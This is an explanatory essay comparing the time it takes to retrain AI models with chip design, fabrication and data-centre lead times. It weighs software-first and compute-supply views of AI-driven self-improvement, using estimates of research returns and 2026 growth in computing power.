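# Would chip-making times slow AI self-improvement? Hardware cycles compared with model retraining

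## The steps in improving AI software and AI hardware

AI self-improvement means using AI systems in the research, engineering and manufacturing that produce better AI systems. AI can help improve both software (the algorithms, data and training methods behind a model) and hardware (the specialised chips on which developers train and run it), but hardware improvements take longer to put into use. A developer can copy software for almost nothing and use an improvement once it has trained a new model, sometimes sooner. Before anyone can use a better chip, engineers must design it, a factory must make it, and technicians must install it in a data centre. Sometimes production must also wait for a new factory or a new type of manufacturing machine. Forecasters of AI progress disagree about whether these slower steps limit the speed of AI-driven improvement.

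The classic statement of AI self-improvement is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that Good only implies the repetition that makes this an explosion, in which each machine creates a successor that is better than itself at creating successors.

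Nothing in the argument says how long any of this takes. A machine that can design a better machine still has to wait for someone to build it, and the argument is silent on how much better the new one will be. Good had touched on both speeds three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). There he imagined educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine", which is a hardware project. In the same essay he credited recent progress to better computers and better programming, "especially the latter", and observed that programmers could now modify a program in minutes where it had once taken weeks. He did not ask what happens to the explosion if one half of the work runs in minutes and the other half needs a construction crew. (His guess for the date of all this was 1978.)

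### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, divides Good's single process into three feedback loops. In each loop, AI does work that makes AI better, and the better AI then does more or better work. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published the paper in March 2025.

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods while the chips stay the same. The main example is an AI company that has automated all its own research and engineering. In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips, for example by automating all the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The number of factories doesn't need to change,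 because each chip does more. In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by taking over the mining, transport, construction and factory work. The extra chips run more AI, which designs better robots.

Work on the same kind of machine can fall into either hardware loop. If AI helps ASML invent a better printing machine, that counts as chip technology, while robots building more copies of the existing machine counts as chip production. Davidson and his co-authors concede that their division is somewhat arbitrary and that each loop could be divided further.

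They also describe the loops as fully automated, but such loops begin with much less automation. Ord counts as self-improvement even cases where people still do nearly all the work. He lists early examples in software, where AI systems have found a more efficient way to multiply matrices (the basic arithmetic of neural networks), helped write their successors' code, and run experiments to improve other AI systems.

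### From an idea to a working model

A software improvement starts as an idea, such as a change to the rule for adjusting a neural network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Researchers then test the idea, typically by training small models with and without the change and comparing the results. These experiments run on chips, so software progress depends on hardware even when nobody is trying to improve the hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks this dependence among the strongest objections to fast progress from software alone, but ultimately finds the objection unconvincing.

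If the idea holds up, the developer builds it into a full-sized training run. The first and largest part of that run is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict an enormous body of text and other data. A better pretraining method doesn't improve a model that has already finished pretraining, so the developer must train a successor from scratch to benefit from it. Forethought considers this retraining, at roughly three months, the main delay in the software loop.

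The next step is post-training, further training that teaches the pretrained model to follow instructions, solve problems or use tools. A developer can apply new post-training methods to an existing model, which takes less time than pretraining a new one. Changing the scaffold, the ordinary program that supplies the model's instructions and tools, is faster still. Ord puts the cycle for redesigning scaffolds at seconds. But he doubts that anyone could get far by changing scaffolds alone, because the scaffold contributes only a tiny part of an AI system's research ability, and an unchanged model that kept rewriting its own scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements.

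Before using a new model, the developer tests what it can do, whether it behaves as intended and whether it is dangerous. A company can use the model for its own research before releasing it to the public, in which case only the checks it requires for internal use delay the next improvement cycle.

A few software improvements include a slower physical step. Forethought mentions algorithms that have to fit new hardware and training data that comes from physical experiments.

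### From a chip design to a data centre

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power and other trends in AI. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), simplifies the process to design, fabrication and packaging. Dividing these stages into smaller steps helps in comparing timescales.

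Chip design begins with the architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory, and how data will travel between them. Circuit design turns that plan into logic gates and then into an exact layout of transistors and wires. To verify the design, engineers simulate the circuit and check that it does what the architecture calls for. They rely throughout on specialised design software, which IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* describes as necessary both for designing AI chips and for validating the designs. Verification matters because a faulty circuit may have to be manufactured again, whereas a programmer can patch a faulty program the same afternoon.

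At tape-out, the designers send the finished design to the manufacturer, which makes the masks, the stencils that carry each layer's pattern. The factory, or fab, then builds the circuits on a disc of silicon (a wafer) one layer at a time, printing a pattern, etching it and adding material. More machines let a fab process more wafers at once, but each wafer's layers must still be added in order. The time from bare silicon to finished circuits is the wafer cycle time, and the share of chips that work is the yield.

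Packaging joins the working pieces together. According to Epoch AI, packaging in chips such as Nvidia's H100 and B200 combines the logic dies, which do the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The packaged chip goes into an accelerator, the accelerator into a server and the server into a rack. To be useful, the chip also needs network equipment, host processors, storage, cooling, a power supply and a building, all of which Epoch AI leaves out of its estimate of what a chip costs.

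The delay before an improvement takes effect varies greatly depending on where it enters this sequence. A new chip design for an existing manufacturing process can often go into production without any change to the fab, but a new manufacturing process must first be introduced there. Improved versions of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only ASML makes and which prints the finest features of advanced chips, must be built and installed before they can process any wafers. The longest delay is for designing a successor to EUV lithography, which Ord estimates would take decades.

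### From machine orders to more chips

Making more chips of an existing design requires manufacturing capacity but no invention. To add capacity, a chipmaker orders lithography machines and other tools, constructs a building with power, water and clean air, installs and calibrates the tools, and then ramps up, which means raising output and yield to a commercial level. If an existing fab has room for more tools, the chipmaker can skip most of the construction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a September 2025 essay, estimates that a major upgrade takes about two years and a new leading-edge fab four to five.

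Figures like these are lead times, the time between deciding on a project and being able to use the result. Epoch AI starts counting when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for a fab, which has no recorded date. It stops somewhere between the first chips, most of which may be faulty, and production at full capacity. Because the start and end are both imprecise, two careful estimates for the same fab could easily differ by many months.

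| Loop | Step | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Idea | Days |
| Software | Experiment | Days to months |
| Software | Training run | Months |
| Software | Post-training | Days to months |
| Software | Testing | Days to months |
| Software | Putting the model to use | Days |
| Chip technology | Architecture | Months to years |
| Chip technology | Circuit design | Months to years |
| Chip technology | Verification | Months |
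| Chip technology | Tape-out | Days |
| Chip technology | Wafer processing | Months |
| Chip technology | Packaging | Days to months |
| Chip technology | Installation in a data centre | Days to months; years if the data centre does not exist yet |
| Chip production | Lithography machines and other tools | Months to years |
| Chip production | Building | Years |
| Chip production | Installation of the tools | Months |
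| Chip production | Ramp-up | Months |

Adding up the rows would overstate the totals because many steps overlap. Engineers verify parts of a chip while they are still designing others, and tools can be ordered while the factory is being built. The slowest row also doesn't have to set the pace of its whole loop, for two reasons given by Davidson and his co-authors. They think that in many cases the slowest components contribute only a small part of the progress (for example, chip design and ASML's research matter more than basic materials science). They also expect the fast components to produce enough AI progress to shorten the slow ones. The first claim can be tested against the historical record, but the second assumes much of what the sceptics deny, namely that fast progress will start before the slow steps hold it up.

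### Delay, yearly supply and gain per cycle

Computing power is growing quickly even though chips take years, as the lower half of the table shows. On Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

The delay before an improvement pays off is different from the amount of new computing power that arrives each year, and from the gain per cycle, which is how much better AI becomes after one trip round a loop. To separate the first two, suppose every chip takes three years from order to working data centre, and buyers double their orders every year, from one million chips in 2023 to eight million in 2026. Deliveries then also double every year, from one million in 2026 to eight million in 2029. When orders grow at a steady rate,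 deliveries grow at the same rate whether the delay is three weeks or three years. A longer delay does lower the level of supply. With the three-year delay in this example, buyers receive an eighth as many chips in any given year as they order that year.

Now let an AI system find, at the start of 2026, a design change that doubles the power of every chip ordered from then on. Deliveries in 2026, 2027 and 2028 stay exactly as they were. In 2029 the eight million new chips arrive with the power of sixteen million old ones. The delay has left present growth untouched and has postponed the response to the improvement by three years. (Bad news travels just as slowly. If all orders stopped in 2026, deliveries would go on rising until 2028.)

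Nvidia had recently begun shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips, when Epoch AI published its figures. But Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, so Nvidia's contribution to the growth up to then came from older designs.

Chip deliveries can grow quickly despite a long delay between order and delivery, as long as orders keep rising for reasons unrelated to earlier deliveries. But when each order depends on what the last delivery made possible, as when AI running on new chips designs the next ones, the delay recurs in every cycle and affects the growth rate.

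The gain from each cycle does not depend on delay or supply, so a short cycle may bring a small gain or a large one. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that selected post-training improvements were each worth as much as having 5 to 30 times more computing power. Such comparisons use a common unit, effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A developer with twice the chips and software three times as efficient has six times the effective compute.

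### Generation time and doubling time

Ord calls the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle its "generation time". He borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In a human population, it is the average age of parents when their children are born. His simplest example is a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises every tenth of a second, however powerful the amplifier is.

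Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double, and it depends on the generation time and on the gain per cycle together:

doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(level after the cycle ÷ level before it)

A software loop that takes three months and raises effective compute by 19% each time doubles it about every twelve months, because the base-2 logarithm of 1.19 is about 0.25 and 3 ÷ 0.25 is 12. A chip loop that takes two years and quadruples effective compute has the same doubling time, because the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2 and 24 ÷ 2 is 12. After two years, both loops have multiplied effective compute by about four. After 21 months, however, the software loop has already multiplied it by about 3.4, while the chip loop has not yet increased it. By then, the software loop has also provided seven chances to use a better AI in the next round, while the chip loop has provided none.

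Doubling time can fall while generation time stays the same. If the three-month software loop began to yield gains of 41% per cycle, its doubling time would drop to six months, and at 100% per cycle to three, though each cycle would still take three months. Faster growth is therefore poor evidence that cycles have become shorter, which is one reason Ord wants AI companies to report their generation times. The arithmetic also needs a quantity that can meaningfully double, such as effective compute, rather than intelligence, which has no agreed scale.

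### The question and three answers

People disagree about whether the slow cycles of the two chip loops limit the growth of AI capability, or whether the software loop can sustain fast growth on its own. The software-first view is that improvements in algorithms and training can build on one another quickly enough, on existing chips, for progress to accelerate before better hardware arrives. The compute-supply view, which Epoch AI develops in its essay on lead times, is that AI progress slows when chips and data centres take longer to add, because experiments and training runs both consume computing power. The slow-start view, one of Forethought's scenarios, is that growth driven by all three loops begins at roughly the pace of the early 2020s because of hardware delays, and later becomes extremely fast.

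## The view that software can improve without waiting for new chips

People who hold the software-first view don't dispute that new chips take years. But in its strongest form, the view predicts a software intelligence explosion, meaning rapid and accelerating progress from software improvements alone. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, test this prediction by imagining that AI takes over all AI research and nobody adds more chips after that. They expect hardware to keep growing in reality, so freezing it makes the test harder to pass. (Davidson also co-wrote Forethought's paper on the three loops.)

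*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent version of the argument. Its 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but also Eth and Davidson, so it updates their case but doesn't independently confirm it.

The argument rests on five premises:

1. Software research is virtual, so AI can take it over early.
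2. AI companies own the data and workflows they need to automate it.
3. One cycle of the software loop takes months.
4. A software improvement also works on chips that companies have already installed.
5. Good ideas get harder to find slowly enough that a growing AI workforce can more than keep up.

The first four premises are reasons to expect software to improve first. Whether software can then keep accelerating by itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and that premise is by far the hardest to establish.

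### Why software would go first

Software research happens on computers, so an AI system can read the code, propose a change, run the test and see the result without anyone doing physical work. AI companies can also generate all the data they need to automate this research, because their own staff do it every day. Chan and colleagues point out that automating its research gives a company a large advantage over its competitors.

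Most chip research is also done on computers, but Forethought expects AI to take longer to automate it than software research. Specialists outside AI companies hold much of the knowledge and pass it from master to apprentice, so AI developers have less data to train a model on. The tasks are also more varied, and hardware experiments must be done physically, which makes automated feedback harder to get. Forethought expects chip production to be automated last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

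Developments since that paper appeared in March 2025 are consistent with software work being automated early. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also reports that AI did 1% of its research and development work in March 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising only at a high level. These figures are self-reported, and research involves more than writing code. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6, a recent OpenAI model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The figures don't show when AI could do all of the research.

 

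Even if AI automated chip research and software research on the same day, the software loop would have an advantage, because a company could retrain its model several times while it waited for one better chip. Chan and colleagues write that companies can put improved AI systems back into research "almost immediately", but this can only apply to a model that has finished training. They acknowledge that training can take three months or more, and that they have no direct evidence of how much such slow processes would delay progress.

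### Chips that companies have already installed

Suppose a company owns 100 units of computing power and adds 50 units a year. If it finds an algorithm that does the same work with half the computing power, its effective compute doubles to 200 as soon as it uses the algorithm. If it instead starts buying chips that are twice as good, only its yearly additions improve, from 50 units to 100.

| Effective compute | At the start | After one year | After two years |
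|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Chip twice as good | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Algorithm twice as efficient | 200 | 300 | 400 |

The better chip raises effective compute by a third after one year and by half after two. The algorithm doubles it throughout, because it runs on both old and new chips. The table also starts when the better chips begin to arrive, so it leaves out the time spent designing and making them.

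In practice the gap between software and hardware is narrower. An algorithm that lets a finished model run on less compute can take effect at once, but one that reduces the compute needed for training helps only from the next training run. Chip purchases have also been growing, whereas the example holds them steady. Epoch AI put the growth in chip sales since 2024 at about 2.5 times a year. If that rate continued for long enough, the total stock of chips would grow just as fast, and 60% of it would always be less than a year old. A chip twice as good would then raise effective compute by 60% after one year and 84% after two, compared with what it would otherwise have been. When sales grow this fast, old chips soon become a small share of the stock, and most of hardware's disadvantage is the wait before the first delivery.

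Installed chips also run the AI systems that do the research. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can then run very many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands for a frontier model, and they expected it to reach many millions within a few years.

Chan and colleagues make a similar estimate for OpenAI. They start with the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that its chips can generate in a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat that as one researcher's daily output. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, though they allow that the estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

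The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need about as much computation to run as current systems. Eth and Davidson consider a less favourable case, in which the system needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. But software improvements would reduce the computation needed, and each halving would double the workforce on the same chips.

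### Returns to software research

A growing workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months. If the one after that needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

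If each doubling instead needs only 50% more papers than the last, the first still takes two months, but the second takes one and a half and the third a little over one. Infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, so the toy model predicts infinite progress by then. Physical limits would prevent that, but growth could be very fast before it reached them.

Returns to software research, written *r*, measure which of these outcomes to expect. The number *r* is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles once. If it is above 1, one doubling of research produces more than one doubling of software. Because the software also does the research, the next doubling of research then arrives sooner than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson's calculations amount to this rule:

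time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. When it is 3, each takes 63% as long as the one before, and when it is 0.7, each takes 35% longer. Progress that slows can still be fast at first. If the first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to the yearly progress of frontier AI when they wrote, including gains from hardware.

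Researchers estimate *r* by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson cite a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on large problems. The number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, and dividing 28 by 7 gives an *r* of about 4. They warn that this calculation relies on questionable assumptions.

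Eth and Davidson also cite estimates from Epoch AI, which analyzed particular fields more carefully. For computer vision, Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers and found an *r* of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These estimates don't cover large language models, but Eth and Davidson report that a preliminary Epoch AI analysis found returns at least as high for them as for computer vision.

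Eth and Davidson then adjust for what such estimates miss. Post-training and faster ways of running models might double *r*, and new capabilities might double it again, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They lower this to between about 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed, because past software progress took place while computing power was growing rapidly.

Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden that *r* is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It explains only briefly that the estimate starts with Epoch AI's results, allows for progress other than efficiency, and includes further adjustments. The estimate counts only cognitive work as input, because the software loop supplies more researchers but no more chips. By the rule above, an *r* of 1.2 means that each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. At the bottom of the range, each would take nearly three times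 as long as the last, and at the top about 61% as long. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50%, leaving aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. A much more confident number would be hard to defend, because the range extends well above and below 1.

Chan and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic about the returns. They use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, however, one of them to 0.38. To work out how fast progress could become, they use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

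dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up with extra labour, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *r* is λ divided by β. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of software depends on A^(λ−β) and rises over time if λ is greater than β.

Averaging over the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues start from the recent pace of software progress, one doubling every 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast, and a year of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

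The λ in this calculation looks too high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but Chan and colleagues warn that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, so that doubling the researchers doubles the speed of progress, and *r* stays the same, the 17 months become about 23. Progress still accelerates, provided that *r* stays above 1 and nothing else slows it.

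A more serious problem is that nobody has measured these returns while the supply of chips stayed constant. Some software ideas work much better with more computing power. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Historical estimates of *r* may therefore be too high, because they count gains that also needed more chips as software progress. Other errors could make the estimates too low, since most leave out post-training. But the chip problem matters most here, because the software-first view is about what happens without more chips.

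### How far software could improve

Even with high returns, acceleration stops when software runs out of room to improve. Forethought estimates that software could become about a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude) more efficient before it approached physical limits. If past patterns held, that would equal about four capability jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Five of the 12 orders of magnitude come from a comparison with human learning. Forethought supposes that the first AI system to match top human experts takes 10^29 calculations to train. Eth and Davidson use an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, which means a person performs about 10^24 in the 30 years (about 10^9 seconds) it takes to become a productive adult. AI training could therefore become 100,000 times more efficient just by matching the brain. This figure depends heavily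 on the starting point. If the first such system needed only 10^27 calculations, the gap would be three orders of magnitude.

The other seven are for software that learns more efficiently than the brain, and the evidence for them is much weaker. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, its author said the estimate of gains beyond the brain came from interviewing various people about possible improvements, asking them to guess how large the gains might be, and having others review the results. The author called the estimates of these limits "especially speculative" and agreed that a much wider range would be fair. One suggestion in the discussion was that a wider range would make dramatic explosions more likely, but it would also leave more room for software to run out of improvements early.

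Taken together, the central estimates imply that if the first doubling took a month and *r* stayed at 1.2, software would go through all 12 orders of magnitude in about nine months, and the last doubling would take about eight hours. Nobody can train a frontier model in eight hours, so long before that point, progress would have to come from changes that don't require retraining, or training would have to become much faster. Eth and Davidson count retraining as one of the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, though they think developers could find ways around it.

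### When chips would still hold software back

A main objection to this view is that AI research requires experiments, which need computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat AI research as a product of cognitive labour and computing power, and ask how far labour can substitute for computing power. If millions of AI researchers had to wait for the same chips to test their ideas, adding more researchers would achieve little. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need, and that researchers could learn more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed.

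Hardware delays would also slow progress again if software improvements ran out early. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software progresses rapidly for about three orders of magnitude and then slows. Forethought equates those three orders of magnitude to roughly one more jump the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Further acceleration would then have to wait for better chips or more factories, and would begin somewhat slowly. In a more rapid scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more, and the resulting AI systems shorten the delays in designing and making chips before software progress levels off.

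Both scenarios begin after AI has taken over the research. Chan and colleagues judge that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, although newer systems are probably getting close. Until it does, AI companies rely on human researchers and a growing supply of chips.

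## The view that the supply of computing power sets the pace

People who hold the compute-supply view accept that better software quickly reaches chips already in use. They argue that researchers need more and more chips to find it. Their case has two premises:

1. AI research needs a growing amount of computing power.
2. Companies can't add computing power faster than builders can finish data centres, power plants and chip factories.

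Epoch AI's essay on lead times contains a detailed argument for the second premise and a forecast specific enough to compare with what happened in 2026.

### Competition for the same chips

An AI company uses its chips to run experiments, train models and answer customers' requests. Epoch AI expects that if the supply of chips slowed, companies would run fewer or smaller experiments and so find new algorithms less easily. Eventually their training runs would have to grow more slowly too. How much this would slow research is disputed.

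Customers also compete for computing power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to generate tokens, with a model of fixed size, was growing about 3.4-fold a year. Demand seemed to be growing about 10-fold a year, though Epoch AI called its figures highly uncertain, partly because it didn't know how large the models in use were. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity for AI agents had grown 4.6-fold over the past year, still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

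Prices also support this view. The hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). None of this proves that researchers are short of chips, because a company can put research first and turn customers away, but each experiment then costs it more in lost revenue.

### Longer lead times at larger scales

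Epoch AI's essay lists what an AI company must do to get more computing power at each level of investment, and how long that takes.

| Main step | Company's investment in computing power | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
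| Significantly upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each dollar figure is the level of investment at which a step becomes necessary, not the price of the step. A company investing $300 billion might need tens or hundreds of millions of chips. TSMC made only one to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024, so existing fabs might not be able to make enough.

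A company can rent hundreds of chips by reserving them a few hours or days ahead. Buying tens of thousands takes longer. Meta needed about six months to add 10,000 chips to one of its research clusters. A company that wants hundreds of thousands often has to construct a building for them.

The lead time grows from about zero at $30 million to between four and five years at $300 billion. That range spans four tenfold increases, so Epoch AI concludes that each one adds roughly a year. The lead time grows faster at the top of the table, where the two tenfold increases from $3 billion to $300 billion add about three years. Later in the essay, Epoch AI mentions the possibility that each tenfold increase adds only "4 months instead of 8 months", which suggests that its main estimate was eight months, not a year. Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference.

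A long lead time doesn't slow growth if orders keep rising at a steady rate. Growth slows only if the lead time keeps getting longer or buyers wait for one delivery before placing the next order. Epoch AI expects both. It thinks investors, who don't know how much a thousandfold increase in computing power would earn, will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see how much the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to continue. The longer each stage takes to build, the later they can make that decision.

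### From 2030 to 2035

The essay's forecast starts with OpenAI, which in 2025 probably had over $15 billion worth of computing power. Epoch AI estimated that this stock was growing 2.2 times a year, because OpenAI's yearly spending on computing had risen from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Without longer lead times, the stock would reach a trillion dollars after:

ln(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(2.2) ≈ 5.3 years

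That is late 2030, counting from mid-2025. Epoch AI puts the date at around 2030 and estimates that longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

Those five extra years are more than the one-year rule seems to allow. Going from $15 billion to a trillion is about 1.8 tenfold increases, so the last order would take only 1.8 years longer to arrive than the first. The rest of the delay comes from waiting again at every stage. Epoch AI mentions that the delays accumulate but gives no formula. A simple rule comes close to its result: each 2.2-fold increase takes one year, plus all the lead time added since the start. A 2.2-fold increase is 0.342 of a tenfold one, so each round adds 0.342 years to the wait in later rounds. Over 5.33 rounds, the total delay is:

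½ × 0.342 × 5.33² ≈ 4.9 years

This moves the trillion-dollar date to late 2035. By the same rule, growth would slow from 2.2 times a year to about 1.4 times by the time the stock reached $300 billion. If each tenfold increase added eight months to the lead time, the trillion-dollar date would be early 2034, and if it added four, mid-2032.

The forecast is for all the computing power a company owns or rents, not the amount used in its largest training run. Epoch AI thought companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold each year for another one or two years, even if their total compute grew more slowly, by giving training a larger share of it. That would leave a smaller share for experiments and customers.

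### Growth in 2026

Growth in 2026 was much faster than this forecast implied, which counts against it. A single year could not have confirmed the forecast, because the simple rule would have lowered growth only from 2.2 to about 2.0 times in the first year.

The combined capital expenditures of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their plans for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, 74% to 79% more than in 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI's spending on computing was growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

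The world's supply of computing power grew more slowly than these companies' spending. According to Epoch AI, it has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown weren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the industry because they started with a small part of it. Epoch AI estimated that they used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. A company with enough money can grow without waiting for a new fab by taking over chips that somebody else would have used. Anthropic did so when it agreed to rent a whole data centre from its competitor xAI. The lead-time table mostly leaves out this kind of growth.

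But a company can't increase its share forever. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power, and their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples. They reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that they can grow only about as fast as total supply. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

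The 2025 forecast therefore looks too pessimistic about how soon the leading companies would slow down. The argument for an eventual slowdown still holds, but it now depends more on the whole industry's supply than on one company's lead times. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop when the slowdown comes, because even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years and new chips would be better than old ones.

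### Data centres and electricity

When Epoch AI wrote its essay, the largest AI supercomputer it knew of was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which needed about 300 megawatts. By November 2026, three sites had more than twice that. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824.

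Measured by computing power, the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, as Epoch AI reported in June 2026. It expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then a return to the trend when two very large sites opened around the end of that year. A pause of more than a year fits the compute-supply view, but if the sites open on time it will have been a gap between projects, not a lasting slowdown. (Epoch AI warns that future sites are more likely to be late than early.)

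The projected completion date of one large project, Meta's Hyperion data centre, has instead moved earlier. In 2025, Epoch AI cited it as an example of a four-to-five-year lead time, with completion in late 2029 or 2030. In its November 2026 ranking, Epoch AI projects completion in 2028.

Even so, large sites take years to finish. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gives start and projected completion dates for six of the project's US sites, and these are about two and a quarter to three and a quarter years apart. Companies can start computing sooner, because they put up several buildings and use each one as it is ready. In Abilene, four of eight buildings were probably working in April 2026. According to Epoch AI's overview page, *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

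Electricity supply is one of the harder things to speed up. The largest US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, though Epoch AI assumes two to three in its table because AI companies have strong reasons to remove obstacles. Sites may also wait a long time to connect to the grid. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will avoid that wait by burning natural gas on site, which probably saves time but costs more. Local politics can also be an obstacle. Lordstown, Ohio, which has one of the sites, has banned future data centres.

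Better chips ease the limit on electricity somewhat. Since mid-2024, the record for electric power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing power has doubled every seven. These trends imply that the record-holding sites get about 1.4 times as much computing power from each megawatt every year. A company that can't get more electricity can therefore still add computing power by replacing its old chips, if it can buy new ones.

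### Which lead times shrink under pressure

xAI finished Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI gives one to two years as typical for such a project. xAI had tried to use Oracle's cloud to train its Grok 3 model, but decided to acquire its own chips because that would be faster. The second Colossus also went up quickly. Epoch AI's data show no computing capacity there in February 2025 and the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s by October. A company that is in enough of a hurry can clearly cut the time for construction and installation.

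xAI's speed didn't create any chips, however. Fabs were already making H100s, so by building quickly xAI got to use its share sooner. If every AI company built its data centres in 122 days, many of the buildings would soon stand empty while their owners waited for chips. One project can jump the queue for scarce parts, but the whole industry can't.

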